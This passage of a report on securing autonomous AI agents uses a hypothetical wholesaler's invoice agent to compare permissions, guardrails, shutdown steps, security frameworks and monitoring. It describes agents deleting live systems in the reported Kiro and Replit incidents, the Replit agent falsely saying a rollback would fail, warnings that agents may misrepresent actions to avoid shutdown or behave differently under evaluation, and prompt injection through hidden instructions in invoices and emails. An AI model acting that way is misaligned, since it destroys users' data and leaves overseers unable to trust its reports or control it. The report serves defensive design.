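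The new evidence in that example concerns assurance, the grounds for believing that an agent is fit for its work. The trading agent was tested under certain market conditions, and those tests may no longer apply if the market is suddenly disrupted, even though neither the agent nor the company's policy has changed. The system could respond by lowering the agent's limits, requiring human approval or allowing it only to make recommendations. It could later restore the agent's authority, but never beyond a ceiling set by a person. At the wholesaler, an overnight model update could cut the agent's £5,000 limit to zero until the new model passes its tests.

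Shajari tested this in trading scenarios with a simulated broker. The tests covered denying actions by default, reducing and restoring authority as the evidence changed, and rejecting out-of-date orders before they reached the broker. He presents the results as evidence that the software works in one field, and does not claim they show that it prevents harm. A company would also have to record which tests support which permissions, and I suspect few do this for their staff or software.

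Other proposals would tighten permissions as the risk rises. South describes one in which the system allows routine actions automatically and asks a person about unusual ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "circuit breakers" that cancel an agent's tokens, and those of every agent further along the chain, if its reputation score drops suddenly or its behaviour looks suspicious. They did not test this. The breakers could plausibly limit the damage from a compromised agent, but they would also let an attacker stop the wholesaler from paying its suppliers by making the invoice agent look suspicious.

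### Permitted access used for the wrong purpose

All these checks ask whether an agent may take an action. An agent can also take permitted actions for a purpose nobody intended.

*When your biggest security risk has never signed a contract*, an opinion article in Computer Weekly, describes an agent that reconciles accounts. It is allowed to read the transaction ledgers and write to a table of discrepancies. When it meets a complicated error, it concludes that comparing the anomaly with data on wealthy customers would help, so it queries their wealth profiles. Its identity is valid and every request is technically legitimate. The logs record what it did but not why. The article calls this a "semantic pivot" and argues that it exposes a gap in the design of access control rather than a configuration mistake.

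The example is less convincing than it first appears. The agent wasn't supposed to read wealth profiles, so it could only have queried them if somebody had given it more access than the job required. A tighter T would have stopped it. Tomašev and colleagues, for instance, suggest limiting an agent to reading specific rows of a database.

Harm is harder to prevent when an agent uses only the permissions its job needs. Suppose the haulier's contract file includes a buyer's note saying that the wholesaler would accept a price 10 per cent higher. To settle the dispute, the invoice agent has to read the file and email the haulier. If it mentions the note in its email, it gives away the wholesaler's negotiating position without exceeding either permission.

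Information-flow control can prevent that mistake. It attaches labels to data and restricts where the data may go, so the agent could read the note without being able to send it outside the company. As Zhou and Zhang put it, access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. But labels wouldn't stop the agent from accepting a false claim by the haulier because paying £1,200 is the quickest way to close the dispute. The payment leaks no data and is within the limit, so the only fault is the agent's reason for making it.

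Computer Weekly proposes intent-bound authorisation, which grants access only when a request fits a goal registered beforehand. A human sponsor cryptographically signs a description of the agent's purpose, and every call carries the agent's declared intent and the sponsor's identity. If the agent tries to reach data outside its task, the system blocks the request and refers it to the sponsor.

An agent's intent is hard to determine. In the article's example, the agent queried the wealth profiles because it concluded they would help with the reconciliation. If asked its intent, it would presumably have said "reconciliation", and a system that checked only this answer would have allowed the query. An agent following a hidden instruction could give the same answer. The sponsor's signature doesn't help, because it proves only that nobody has altered the description of the goal, not that this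 request serves it. The rule about data outside the task would have blocked the query, and that rule is an ordinary limit on access.

The system could instead infer the intent from the agent's actions, probably using another model. Zhou and Zhang describe Task Shield, which checks whether an action contributes to the user's task. They distinguish this kind of relevance from permission. Looking at wealthy customers' data might well be relevant to an accounting error. A model that judges relevance can also make mistakes or be misled by the same false invoice as the agent, so the company would have replaced a hard rule with another judgement.

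Inferring intent works better when it happens once, before the work starts. South describes a system in which a user approves a plain instruction, such as booking travel for a conference, and software turns it into a specific set of permissions. These become fixed rules that hold even if the agent misunderstands the instruction. A model may still choose the wrong permissions, but at that point it has read only the user's request and nothing from a stranger. Conseca, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, similarly derives its limits only from context that its designers marked as trusted.

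Purchases are an easier case because a buyer's intent can often be written as conditions that software can check. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which South also describes, records the user's instruction in a signed "Intent Mandate" and the approval of a specific purchase in a "Cart Mandate". If the user has authorised a purchase in advance, the agent can create the Cart Mandate itself, but only if the purchase exactly meets the conditions in the Intent Mandate. The wholesaler could do something similar for routine orders. Instructions such as "Settle this dispute fairly" are much harder to turn into conditions, so for those tasks it is probably better to keep the amounts small and have somebody review the results.

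### The AWS outage

The best-known dispute over an agent's permissions concerns Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported in the Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* that a system used by AWS customers went down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". The article also reported that Amazon's AI tools had been involved in at least two outages.

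Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It said the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions attached to an account), and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer enquiries about it. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

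According to The Decoder, Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, and it called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. It also said that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. This differs slightly from saying there was no second incident, but the two statements are compatible if Amazon was counting only customer-facing services as AWS.

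The two explanations of the December outage don't really contradict each other. Amazon explained what made the deletion possible, while the Financial Times's sources said that Kiro chose to delete the environment. Amazon's rebuttal neither confirmed nor denied that claim. In terms of the rule, Amazon says that U was too large. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the AI tools reportedly had the same permissions as human operators, and that nobody had to review their changes. If so, A was as large as U and there was no separate T, so a mistake in the engineer's role was also a mistake in the agent's permissions.

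Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. An engineer asked to make a small fix to a live system would probably have hesitated before deleting it, but it's unclear whether that applies here, because none of the public accounts describes the fault or the instruction that Kiro received. Amazon said it had not seen evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it hasn't published figures that would let outsiders check. Each side also has reasons to favour its own account. Amazon sells Kiro, while the newspaper's sources were anonymous, and some Amazon employees had doubts about the company's push to use such tools.

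Amazon made a similar argument in March about a separate series of outages. Fortune (2026) reports that the company said only one of them had involved AI, and that its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have. Internal documents had originally listed changes made with the help of generative AI as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone removed the reference before the meeting to discuss the incidents.

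After the December outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. That is a reasonable fix whether the mistake was the engineer's or the agent's, because a colleague could catch either. A rule barring Kiro from deleting live environments, whoever is using it, would have been easier to apply and would have worked even with the engineer's role misconfigured.

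## Guardrails: what security frameworks require and what each kind can stop

A guardrail is a limit on an agent's actions, such as a rule against deleting live systems. A company can write the rule into the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow it. It can also enforce the rule outside the model, in the systems the agent uses, which then block the deletion even if the model attempts it. Vendors call both "guardrails", so a buyer should ask what happens when the model doesn't follow the rule.

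### The Replit database

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, whose tools let people build software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did this during a "code and action freeze", when nothing should have changed, and despite instructions not to proceed without human approval.

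The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself. When he asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had panicked. Models can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true, so this answer is little evidence of the real cause. Most of the public account rests on Lemkin's posts and the agent's statements, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the live production database.

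The database can't have enforced the freeze, or the deletion would have failed. Masad's main remedy was to separate development databases from production ones automatically, so that an agent building a new feature works on test data and can't reach customers' records. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying this would prevent such deletions "categorically", which is fair for an agent confined to development. But somebody still has to move finished changes to the live system, and an agent with that job would need access to it.

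Replit also improved its rollback system, which makes a deletion easier to undo, and began work on a planning-only mode in which users can discuss changes but the agent cannot make them.

### What instructions are good for

If the wholesaler's agents receive ten emails a night asking for a change of bank details, and they obey the rule against making such changes 99.9 per cent of the time, they will still break it about four times a year. An attacker can succeed more often by trying different wordings until one works.

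The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends setting limits in software over setting them in prompts, especially for riskier actions. Agents may bypass or "forget" a rule in a prompt, and different users tend to word the same rule differently. If an agent shouldn't use a tool, the company should make the tool unavailable to it.

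Some risks are hard to capture in fixed rules. No list of words will identify every abusive email, for example, and IMDA accepts that a model may be the best check in such cases. A checking model works outside the agent, but it can make mistakes too. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company whose agent fills in security questionnaires, combines a model's judgement with a fixed rule. A second model and a set of automatic measures grade each answer, and the software ends the run if the agent fails three times.

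Cyber Sierra also found that its agent was relying on expired documents. It organised the documents so that only current ones reached the agent, rather than telling the agent to check the dates. The wholesaler could keep last year's freight contracts from its agent in the same way.

Instructions are still worth writing because they take almost no effort, and explicit rules worked well in the experiments by Pochampally and by Ozer and Nti. Instructions reduce how often an agent runs into an enforced limit, but a company needs that limit for when the instructions fail.

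### Six enforced guardrails and the hesitation they replace

| Guardrail | Example at the wholesaler | What it replaces in a clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Allow-list | The agent can use five functions and no others | Conscience and fear, which keep her out of an unlocked salary folder |
| Isolation | The agent works on a copy of the supplier register | Giving up before she finds another way in |
| Cap | The agent can pay out at most £20,000 a day | Slowness and tiredness |
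| Delay | New bank details take effect after three working days | Slowness, which gives others time to have doubts |
| Circuit breaker | Five refusals suspend the agent | Giving up after a few failures |
| Stop with revoked credentials | IT ends the run and cancels the agent's access | Going home |

None of these replaces the clerk's doubt about a strange email. They limit what happens when nobody doubts it.

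### Limiting what an agent can reach

An allow-list names the actions an agent may take, and the software refuses all others. A deny-list names only the forbidden actions, which suits agents poorly because somebody has to think of every bad action in advance. The invoice agent's allow-list might let it find an order, read a contract, flag an invoice, draft an email and schedule a payment. If it reads a hidden instruction to delete a supplier, it has no function for doing so.

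IMDA also suggests requiring strict input formats. The payment function could accept only an order number and take the payee and amount from the order itself, so the agent could not enter a thief's account number.

A list of approved tools that includes a web browser or a command line permits almost anything a person could do at that computer. Tencent, whose coding agent CodeBuddy is one of IMDA's company cases, describes a subtler problem. A developer approves a command that fetches a web page, and a later command begins the same way but also writes a file. CodeBuddy can ask for fresh approval if it notices the addition. An attacker might also tamper with an approved tool, so the Australian Signals Directorate advises companies to list specific versions and check them regularly.

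The main drawback of an allow-list is that useful work stops until somebody extends it. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, accepted this drawback when it introduced agentic coding assistants in October 2025. At first it allowed no connections to external tools through the Model Context Protocol, then it built a way for developers to connect to approved servers.

Isolation removes an agent's routes to a system. If an agent's network has no connection to the contracts archive, all 200 of its attempts to get in will fail. The Directorate also recommends keeping agents in environments where they can't write to logs, which would have protected the firewall logs in its scenario about the patching agent.

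A company can isolate data as well as systems. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, uses an agent to run its payroll but keeps salaries and bank details inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor. The agent receives only reference numbers, so a hidden instruction could not make it reveal somebody's salary. This is the company's own description, and the agent could presumably still send the protected area a wrong instruction.

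Agents built into purchased software need similar treatment. MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, restricts each of these agents to the product it came with by default. The supplier has presumably tested its agent on its own platform, but may not have tested how it acts across several platforms.

An agent needs some connections to be useful, and attackers will use those connections. The invoice agent has to receive invoices, which may contain hidden instructions, and send payments. Isolation can also be a nuisance for staff. GovTech's first design required complicated set-ups on developers' own machines, and it later switched to a simpler one. But isolation can reduce the need for other controls. GovTech lets agents run some commands inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment, without asking for approval each time.

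### Limiting speed and making mistakes reversible

A cap limits how much an agent can do in a given time. It has to cover totals as well as single actions, because an agent that may pay up to £5,000 at a time could send a thief £4,900 a hundred times. The largest possible loss is roughly

c × k × d

where c is the daily cap per agent, k is the number of agents and d is the number of days until somebody notices. With a cap of £20,000, twenty branches and a three-day weekend, that is £1.2 million. A single cap of £60,000 a day shared by all the branches would reduce it to £180,000.

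Terminal 3 sets a ceiling for each payroll run, equal to the base salaries plus a margin. If salaries came to £400,000 and the margin were 5 per cent, a fraud of up to £20,000 could fit under the ceiling. A smaller margin would be safer but would block more legitimate expense claims. The wholesaler would face the same trade-off at the end of each quarter, when many invoices fall due together.

Caps on computing costs prevent a runaway agent from producing a huge bill, but attackers can exploit them. The Directorate describes "sponge attacks", which make a system use up its resources on pointless work. An attacker who sends the invoice agent enough sixty-page invoices might exhaust its nightly budget by midnight, leaving the real invoices unpaid.

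A delay helps with actions that nobody can undo. The accounting system might hold a change of bank details for three working days, the mail system might keep an agent's messages in an outbox for an hour, and a deleted file might stay in a recycle bin for a month. The Directorate goes further for audit records and recommends quarantining any deletion request until a person approves it.

How long the delay should last depends on how quickly people notice mistakes. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance in each working hour that somebody spots a false change of bank details. The chance of catching the change is then 57 per cent after one eight-hour day and 92 per cent after three. But with the longer delay, a supplier with a genuine new account may wait three days for its money.

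It can be hard to judge whether an action is reversible. IMDA contrasts rescheduling a meeting, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email outside the company. It also warns that changing a record may trigger obligations elsewhere, such as under a contract. The wholesaler could cancel a mistaken order in its own database within seconds, but by then the supplier may have started cutting the steel. Backups may not help if the agent's account can delete them too. The agent may also be wrong about whether a backup works, as Lemkin discovered, so staff should test backups themselves.

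### Stopping an agent

A circuit breaker automatically suspends an agent when a monitored value crosses a threshold. Simple breakers count events such as refused requests, while more complicated ones look for unusual behaviour. Forrester's AEGIS framework for securing agents recommends circuit breakers once a company has governance, identity and data security in place.

The threshold has to balance mistaken suspensions against the number of attempts a misbehaving agent gets. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 requests a night and 0.5 per cent of them fail for harmless reasons, such as a busy server. A breaker that trips at the fifth failure would suspend the agent on about 56 per cent of ordinary nights. One that trips at the fifteenth would almost never do so by mistake, but an agent looking for a way into the archive would get 15 attempts instead of five. If each attempt has an independent 1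 per cent chance of success, the agent's overall chance of getting in would rise from about 5 to 14 per cent.

A better breaker would ignore failures caused by busy servers and count only requests that the agent had no permission to make. Forrester's public guide, *The AEGIS Framework*, mentions malfunction, incomplete training and manipulation as possible causes of repeated refusals. Security staff have to work out the cause before they restart the agent. A breaker that counts refusals also can't stop a hijacked agent that makes only permitted requests.

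The last resort is to shut the agent down, which takes several steps:

1. Turn off the triggers, so that the next email doesn't start a new run.
2. End the current run and those of any sub-agents.
3. Revoke the agent's credentials in every system, including the tokens it has passed to other agents.
4. Cancel any payments and messages still in a queue.
5. Keep the memory and logs for the investigator, and don't let a restarted agent use that memory until someone has checked it.

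If IT ends the run but leaves the credentials valid, a thief or another copy of the agent can keep using them. If IT only revokes the credentials, the program keeps running and may look for other credentials. Revocation may also take effect late. If the accounting system accepts any token until it expires, and tokens last ten minutes, an agent that changes 600 records an hour could alter another 100.

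The switch should be outside the agent's control, and nobody should rely on the agent's own report that it has stopped. The Directorate warns that agents may misrepresent their actions to avoid a shutdown.

Shutting down an agent also stops its work, so the disruption depends on who can take over. As agents do more of the routine tasks that new staff used to learn on, employees may forget how to do them or never learn. IMDA therefore advises companies to maintain basic skills. If no clerk at the wholesaler can still match invoices by hand, the finance team will be reluctant to stop the agent even when it should.

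### Least agency

The six guardrails mostly limit an agent's actions, while least agency also limits its decisions. Forrester defines least agency as the minimum decision scope and capability an agent needs for its task, bounded by time, context and role. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the security organisation OWASP uses the same term for granting agents only the minimum autonomy that safe, bounded tasks require.

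Two agents with identical access can differ in agency. Suppose both can read orders and schedule payments. One pays each matched invoice on its due date. The other decides which suppliers to pay first, whether to accept a partial delivery and when to create a sub-agent. The two are equivalent under least privilege because they use the same systems, but the first is preferable under least agency unless the job needs the second agent's decisions.

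Access rules do not apply to the decisions a model makes internally, so a company can enforce least agency only by turning it into something software can check. At Bank of Singapore, for instance, agents draft memos on where a customer's wealth came from. They start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, each does one narrow job such as extracting figures or checking a draft, and a person decides what to do with the memo. IMDA recommends building a required sequence of steps into the workflow in this way rather than asking the agent to follow it.

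Least agency also has a drawback. If the wholesaler specifies every step, it has more or less written an ordinary program, and the agent will handle unusual invoices no better than that program would. For routine invoices, an ordinary program might be the better choice anyway.

### What the main frameworks require

The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its partners came out on 1 May 2026. People often call it the Five Eyes guidance, after the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It groups the risks under five headings:

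- Privilege risks arise when an agent has too much access or somebody steals its identity, as with the procurement agent.
- Design and configuration risks include checking permissions only at start-up and separating agents poorly.
- Behaviour risks include misread goals, loopholes, deception and hidden instructions.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and data.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which decision caused an error.

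The structural risks are the least familiar. In the agencies' hypothetical example, a small fault makes several agents hand vague tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then make up results, which others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious tool, and the tool's instructions spread to the others. Testing each agent separately might not reveal this failure, because it depends on how the agents interact.

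The agencies recommend most of the guardrails above, along with phased deployment and defaults that make an agent stop and ask a person when it is uncertain. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They also say organisations should put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards and tests mature. They suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may carry less risk.

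Singapore launched its framework on 22 January 2026, and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the government's announcement, calls it the world's first such guide for companies. The framework asks companies to assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and help users act responsibly. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

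OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, starts from the risks instead. OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 people. The risks in the table below come from OWASP, and the examples and matching controls are illustrations.

| OWASP risk | Example at the wholesaler | Control that limits the damage |
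|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | An invoice contains a hidden instruction | Allow-list, delay |
| Tool misuse | The agent emails a contract to a competitor | Allow-list of recipients |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent uses a manager's login | Separate identity |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | A thief tampers with a document reader | Approved versions, isolation |
| Unexpected code execution | A spreadsheet gets the agent to run a program | Isolation |
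| Memory and context poisoning | A false note about bank details persists | Delay, checks against the register |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | A thief poses as the contracts agent | Proof of identity for every message |
| Cascading failures | One wrong price spreads to twenty branches | Cap, circuit breaker |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A clerk believes a confident but false explanation | None of the six guardrails |
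| Rogue agents | An agent pursues a goal nobody gave it | Stop with revoked credentials |

One of these risks can lead to another. TechRepublic describes a chain in which a hijacked goal leads to misuse of a tool, then cascading failures, and finally people trusting the agent too much.

A hijacked invoice agent still has a genuine identity, so identity controls can only limit what it can access and make it easier to stop. But vendors can interpret the list to suit their products. *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026), published by Auth0, which sells identity software, calls an identity layer the best way to stop goal hijacking and tool misuse.

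AEGIS is a commercial product, though Forrester also publishes a free guide to it. The framework has 39 controls in six domains: governance, risk and compliance; identity and access management; data security and privacy; application security; threat management; and zero trust architecture. Forrester recommends adopting them in four phases. Governance comes in the first three months, identity and data security by month six, security throughout the agent's development and use by the end of the year, and zero trust after that.

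Starting with governance makes sense, because a company can't restrict agents it doesn't know about. But the guide leaves network separation, least-agency constraints and limits on the interfaces agents call to the last phase, after twelve months. The first phase includes rules that software can apply automatically, so a company following the plan would have some enforced limits in the first year. Still, a wholesaler whose agent can already pay suppliers should restrict the payment function right away, or keep the agent away from payments until the limits exist.

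TechTarget's *How the AEGIS framework mitigates agentic AI risks* mostly relays Forrester's account but adds some practical drawbacks. Companies need people who understand both AI and security architecture, and older systems may need substantial modernisation before they can support the controls.

### A separate discipline or ordinary cyber security

Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* claims that the agencies' guidance matches the firm's AEGIS framework "almost point for point". It says the two overlap because both respond to the fact that existing security frameworks are insufficient for agents.

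The claim about the controls is fairly accurate. Both documents call for separate agent identities, minimal access, monitoring and human approval for high-impact actions. But Forrester's explanation omits an important part of the guidance. The agencies see gaps in the security tools for agents, but they still want organisations to work within existing frameworks because AI systems are fundamentally IT systems. Forrester has an interest in the two documents matching, since the same post invites clients to book a session about it.

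Forrester also says that AEGIS turns human oversight into formal controls, while the guidance only recommends it. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because a consultancy's controls are also optional until a company adopts them.

Forrester's marketing overstates the difference between the two positions. The six domains of AEGIS are mostly existing branches of security work, and Forrester maps its controls to established standards. IMDA takes a middle view that the risks are familiar from software and language models but can appear in new ways.

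The agencies have the stronger argument. Replit's main remedy was to separate test data from live data, which careful software teams did long before AI agents existed. Caps, allow-lists and backups are just as old. Agents do need some new work, especially on prompt injection and on testing how several agents behave together. The team that already runs the company's access controls can do this work, whereas a separate team might write rules that nobody builds into the accounting system.

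### How much autonomy to allow now

The Five Eyes guidance is the strictest on this question. The wholesaler's invoice agent pays suppliers and edits bank details, which is hard to describe as low-risk, so the agencies probably would not accept it. The agent could still match invoices and prepare payments for a clerk to send.

IMDA leaves more to the company. It suggests weighing how serious an error would be, how easy it would be to reverse, how much freedom the agent has and how much outside material the agent reads. It then suggests requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, including payments.

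One of its cases shows how such an assessment can go wrong. Dayos, an automation company, replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. It sorted tickets into three tiers:

- About 60 per cent, such as password resets and requests for access, have low severity and are fully reversible. The agent handles them without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.
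- About 30 per cent, such as faulty connections between systems, are riskier. The agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it.
- The remaining 10 per cent, such as security changes and releases to live systems, are off limits to the agent.

The method is sensible, but password resets look out of place in the lowest tier. IT can reverse a reset in seconds, but it can't reverse what a thief did with the new password, and a review two weeks later would come too late. Dayos may have other checks on who requests a reset. A company that copies the scheme should consider whether it can reverse an action's consequences as well as the action itself.

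Stability Solutions, another company in IMDA's collection, runs 26 agents around the clock across almost all of its functions and gives them access to as much information as possible. This is far from the agencies' advice and hard to reconcile with IMDA's own recommendation to keep access to a minimum. The company limits the data available to an agent that talks to outsiders, and employees check outsiders' messages before the agent reads them. Giving the internal agents broader access is reasonable only if they never read text from outsiders, which is difficult to guarantee once an agent opens emails or web pages.

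Neither OWASP's principle of least agency nor Forrester sets a fixed limit on autonomy. Forrester wants security leaders to move from "block or allow" to "probability of success", but probability alone is a poor guide because it leaves out the size of the loss. If an agent is right 98 per cent of the time and a mistaken payment is lost entirely, the expected loss is £1 on a £50 payment and £1,000 on a £50,000 one. In TechTarget's account of Forrester's approach, the assessment also covers potential impact, which makes it more sensible. Somebody still has to turn that assessment into a decision to allow or block each payment.

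Limiting agents to low-risk tasks is the right starting point for most companies, partly because many aren't ready for more. TechTarget cites a 2026 Deloitte report in which only 21 per cent of organisations had a mature model for governing autonomous agents, though Deloitte sells advice on the subject and so has a reason to find companies unprepared. As a permanent rule, the limit would be too restrictive, because controls can make more tasks low-risk. Paying a £40 stationery invoice can be a low-risk task if there is a low cap on payments, a fixed list of payees and a three-day delay on new bank details. The agencies themselves recommend giving an agent more autonomy gradually, as evidence about it builds up.

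### Evidence that guardrails reduce incidents

The frameworks offer better evidence of what can go wrong than of how much their controls help. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) says that its entries respond to real incidents. That is good evidence that the risks exist, but it doesn't show that companies that follow the advice have fewer incidents.

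The Five Eyes guidance relies on hypothetical scenarios, and neither it nor Forrester's public guide gives figures for the effect of any control. The companies in IMDA's collection mostly report savings. Cyber Sierra, for example, says its agent cut a task from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes, but this does not show whether the controls prevented errors.

The agreement between frameworks is also weak evidence that their recommended controls work. The Directorate recommends OWASP's material for analysing threats, and IMDA also refers readers to it. Documents that draw on each other tend to recommend the same controls whether or not those controls work.

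The Directorate acknowledges that agents are difficult to test. Small changes of wording can alter an evaluation's result, tests capture only part of what happens in real use, and models may behave differently when they are being evaluated. The agencies conclude that these gaps can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

That is a serious problem for guardrails that depend on a model's judgement, such as a filter that looks for malicious instructions. Benchmarks can still help. The checking program that Chen and colleagues built reduced unsafe runs, but it may not achieve the same improvement in an accounts department.

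A fixed limit is easier to verify. A working £5,000 cap rejects a £6,000 payment, so a company only has to check that the cap works. IMDA advises companies to test such restrictions by attempting forbidden actions before deployment. The wholesaler can do this without the model, using a short script that runs with the agent's credentials on a copy of the accounting system. The script tries to make a payment above the cap, delete a supplier and change bank details for the thirteenth time in an hour. If the system refuses all three requests, it will also refuse them from the agent, however persuasive the email that prompted them.

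Such a test can't show whether total losses will fall. A thief who meets a £5,000 cap may send smaller invoices, and a clerk who finds the agent too restricted may give it her own login. To find out, a company would have to record incidents and near misses before and after it introduces a control, ideally in some branches before others. The wholesaler could test its delay on bank details this way across its twenty branches, but because serious fraud is rare, the company might need to count blocked attempts rather than stolen money.

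## Monitoring agents that run continuously

Nobody is watching at 04:31 to notice a thief who stays within every limit, so the wholesaler needs a record that people can read later and software that raises an alarm in the meantime. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended both in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### What the log has to contain

Suppose the invoice agent settles a haulier's disputed invoice overnight. Weeks later, the wholesaler's buyer realises that the haulier knows the highest price the company would accept. An investigator needs five things to find out whether the agent gave it away:

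| Record | In this case | What she can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | An email from the haulier at 04:30 | Who or what started the run |
| Data read | The full text of the email and the contract file | What could have influenced the agent |
| Tool call | "Send email", with the address and the whole message | What the agent tried to do |
| Authority used | Invoice agent, run 9127, standing grant for supplier emails | Why the system allowed it |
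| Result | The mail system accepted the message at 04:31 | Whether it happened |

She needs the version of the instructions as well as the model version. Computer Weekly suggests testing whether a company can identify, within 60 seconds, the exact version of the instructions behind an agent's mistake and the person legally responsible. The time limit is arbitrary, but a company that didn't record the version may never recover it.

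Rerunning an agent is no substitute for a record of what the model received and did the first time. An engineer can study an ordinary script by running it again on the same input, but the Australian Signals Directorate warns that an agent may act differently even when the prompt looks identical, partly because a model's output has some randomness.

These records get large because the scaffold usually resends everything so far to the model at each exchange. If each of 40 exchanges adds 1,000 words, the model receives 820,000 words in total, of which only 40,000 are new. Saving only the new words makes the log about twenty times smaller without losing any information.

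The records are also scattered across the mail system, the accounting system and the scaffold, so each should carry the run number. The wholesaler can't see everything that some tools do. If a document-reading service passes a scan to another firm, the wholesaler's log will show only the text that came back. The Directorate also recommends checking agents' reports against system logs, which would expose an agent that reports a payment missing from the accounting system.

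### Valid calls without a purpose

Many systems keep only a list of calls. For run 9127 it might look like this:

| Time | Call | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 04:30:12 | Read email from haulier | Allowed |
| 04:30:20 | Open haulier's contract file | Allowed |
| 04:30:41 | Look up haulier's orders | Allowed |
| 04:31:03 | Send email to haulier | Allowed |

An agent would leave these four lines whether it settled the dispute properly or followed a hidden instruction to send the haulier the buyer's notes. The logs in Computer Weekly's ledger example had the same gap, because they recorded what the agent did but not why.

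The full text of both emails would probably show the investigator what happened. If the haulier's message contains a hidden request for the notes and the reply includes them, that is strong evidence of the cause, though not proof. But nobody can read every email an agent handles, so companies use software to choose which runs to review.

### Baselines built for staff

Behavioural detection starts with a baseline, a description of what is normal for an account. Suppose Priya emails an average of 10 outside addresses a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) of 2. The software might raise an alert if her account emails more than 16 in a day, which is three standard deviations above the average. A thief who used her account to email 80 outside addresses in a day would trigger the alert.

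This works for Priya because her habits change slowly. An agent has no working hours to depart from, and its behaviour varies more. If it opens 15 files per invoice on average, with a standard deviation of 9, the same rule raises an alert only above 42, three standard deviations over the average. A hijacked run that opens two contracts on top of the average 15 files reaches only 17. Comparing disputes only with other disputes would narrow the range.

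A baseline that keeps updating can also end up counting an attack as normal behaviour. *From Noise to Signal* (2026), which compares methods for finding anomalies in security logs, notes that statistical baselines catch abrupt changes but may lose sensitivity when odd behaviour persists and becomes part of the norm.

One remedy is a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up deviations that are individually too small to matter. Say the agent normally emails 10 outside addresses a night, and a thief gets it to email 13, which is still below the limit of 16. A CUSUM that ignores one extra address a night and adds up the other two would reach 10 on the fifth night, passing an alarm level of 9. The CUSUM needs a fixed baseline, because an average that included the new nights would creep up towards 13.

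Fixed baselines go out of date when the supplier changes the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the new model drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. A company that kept the old model's alert count as its baseline could miss a problem that brought the count back to its former level. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that changes to the tools, the documents the system retrieves or the rules on what the model refuses can also shift the baseline.

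*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), which applies CUSUM to agents' activity records, found that its alarms had to be recalibrated for each deployment. The wholesaler could recalibrate the alarms while it retests the agent after a model update. If it sets the new baseline from live work instead, an attack during the first week will count as normal.

Unlike twenty clerks, twenty copies of an agent should handle similar invoices in the same way, so a copy that has been sent a malicious email may stand out from the other nineteen. Comparing the copies won't reveal the problem if all twenty receive the email or a model update affects them all, so each copy also needs to be compared with its own past behaviour.

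An agent's behaviour also reveals little about whether the company has authorised it, which has to be checked against the register. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested a detector for unapproved agents on employees' computers, using an agent and an ordinary program that ran the same script with the same pattern of connections. The two differed only in the remote service they contacted, so a detector that ignored the service had to flag both or neither.

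Research on detecting unusual sequences of actions is at an early stage. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, found no approach in its collection that directly addressed anomalies in what agents execute, although some work monitored agents' tool use.

### Ten harmful actions in a million

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose a large company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. The detector catches 99 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. On an average day it raises

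10 × 0.99 = 9.9 real alarms

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

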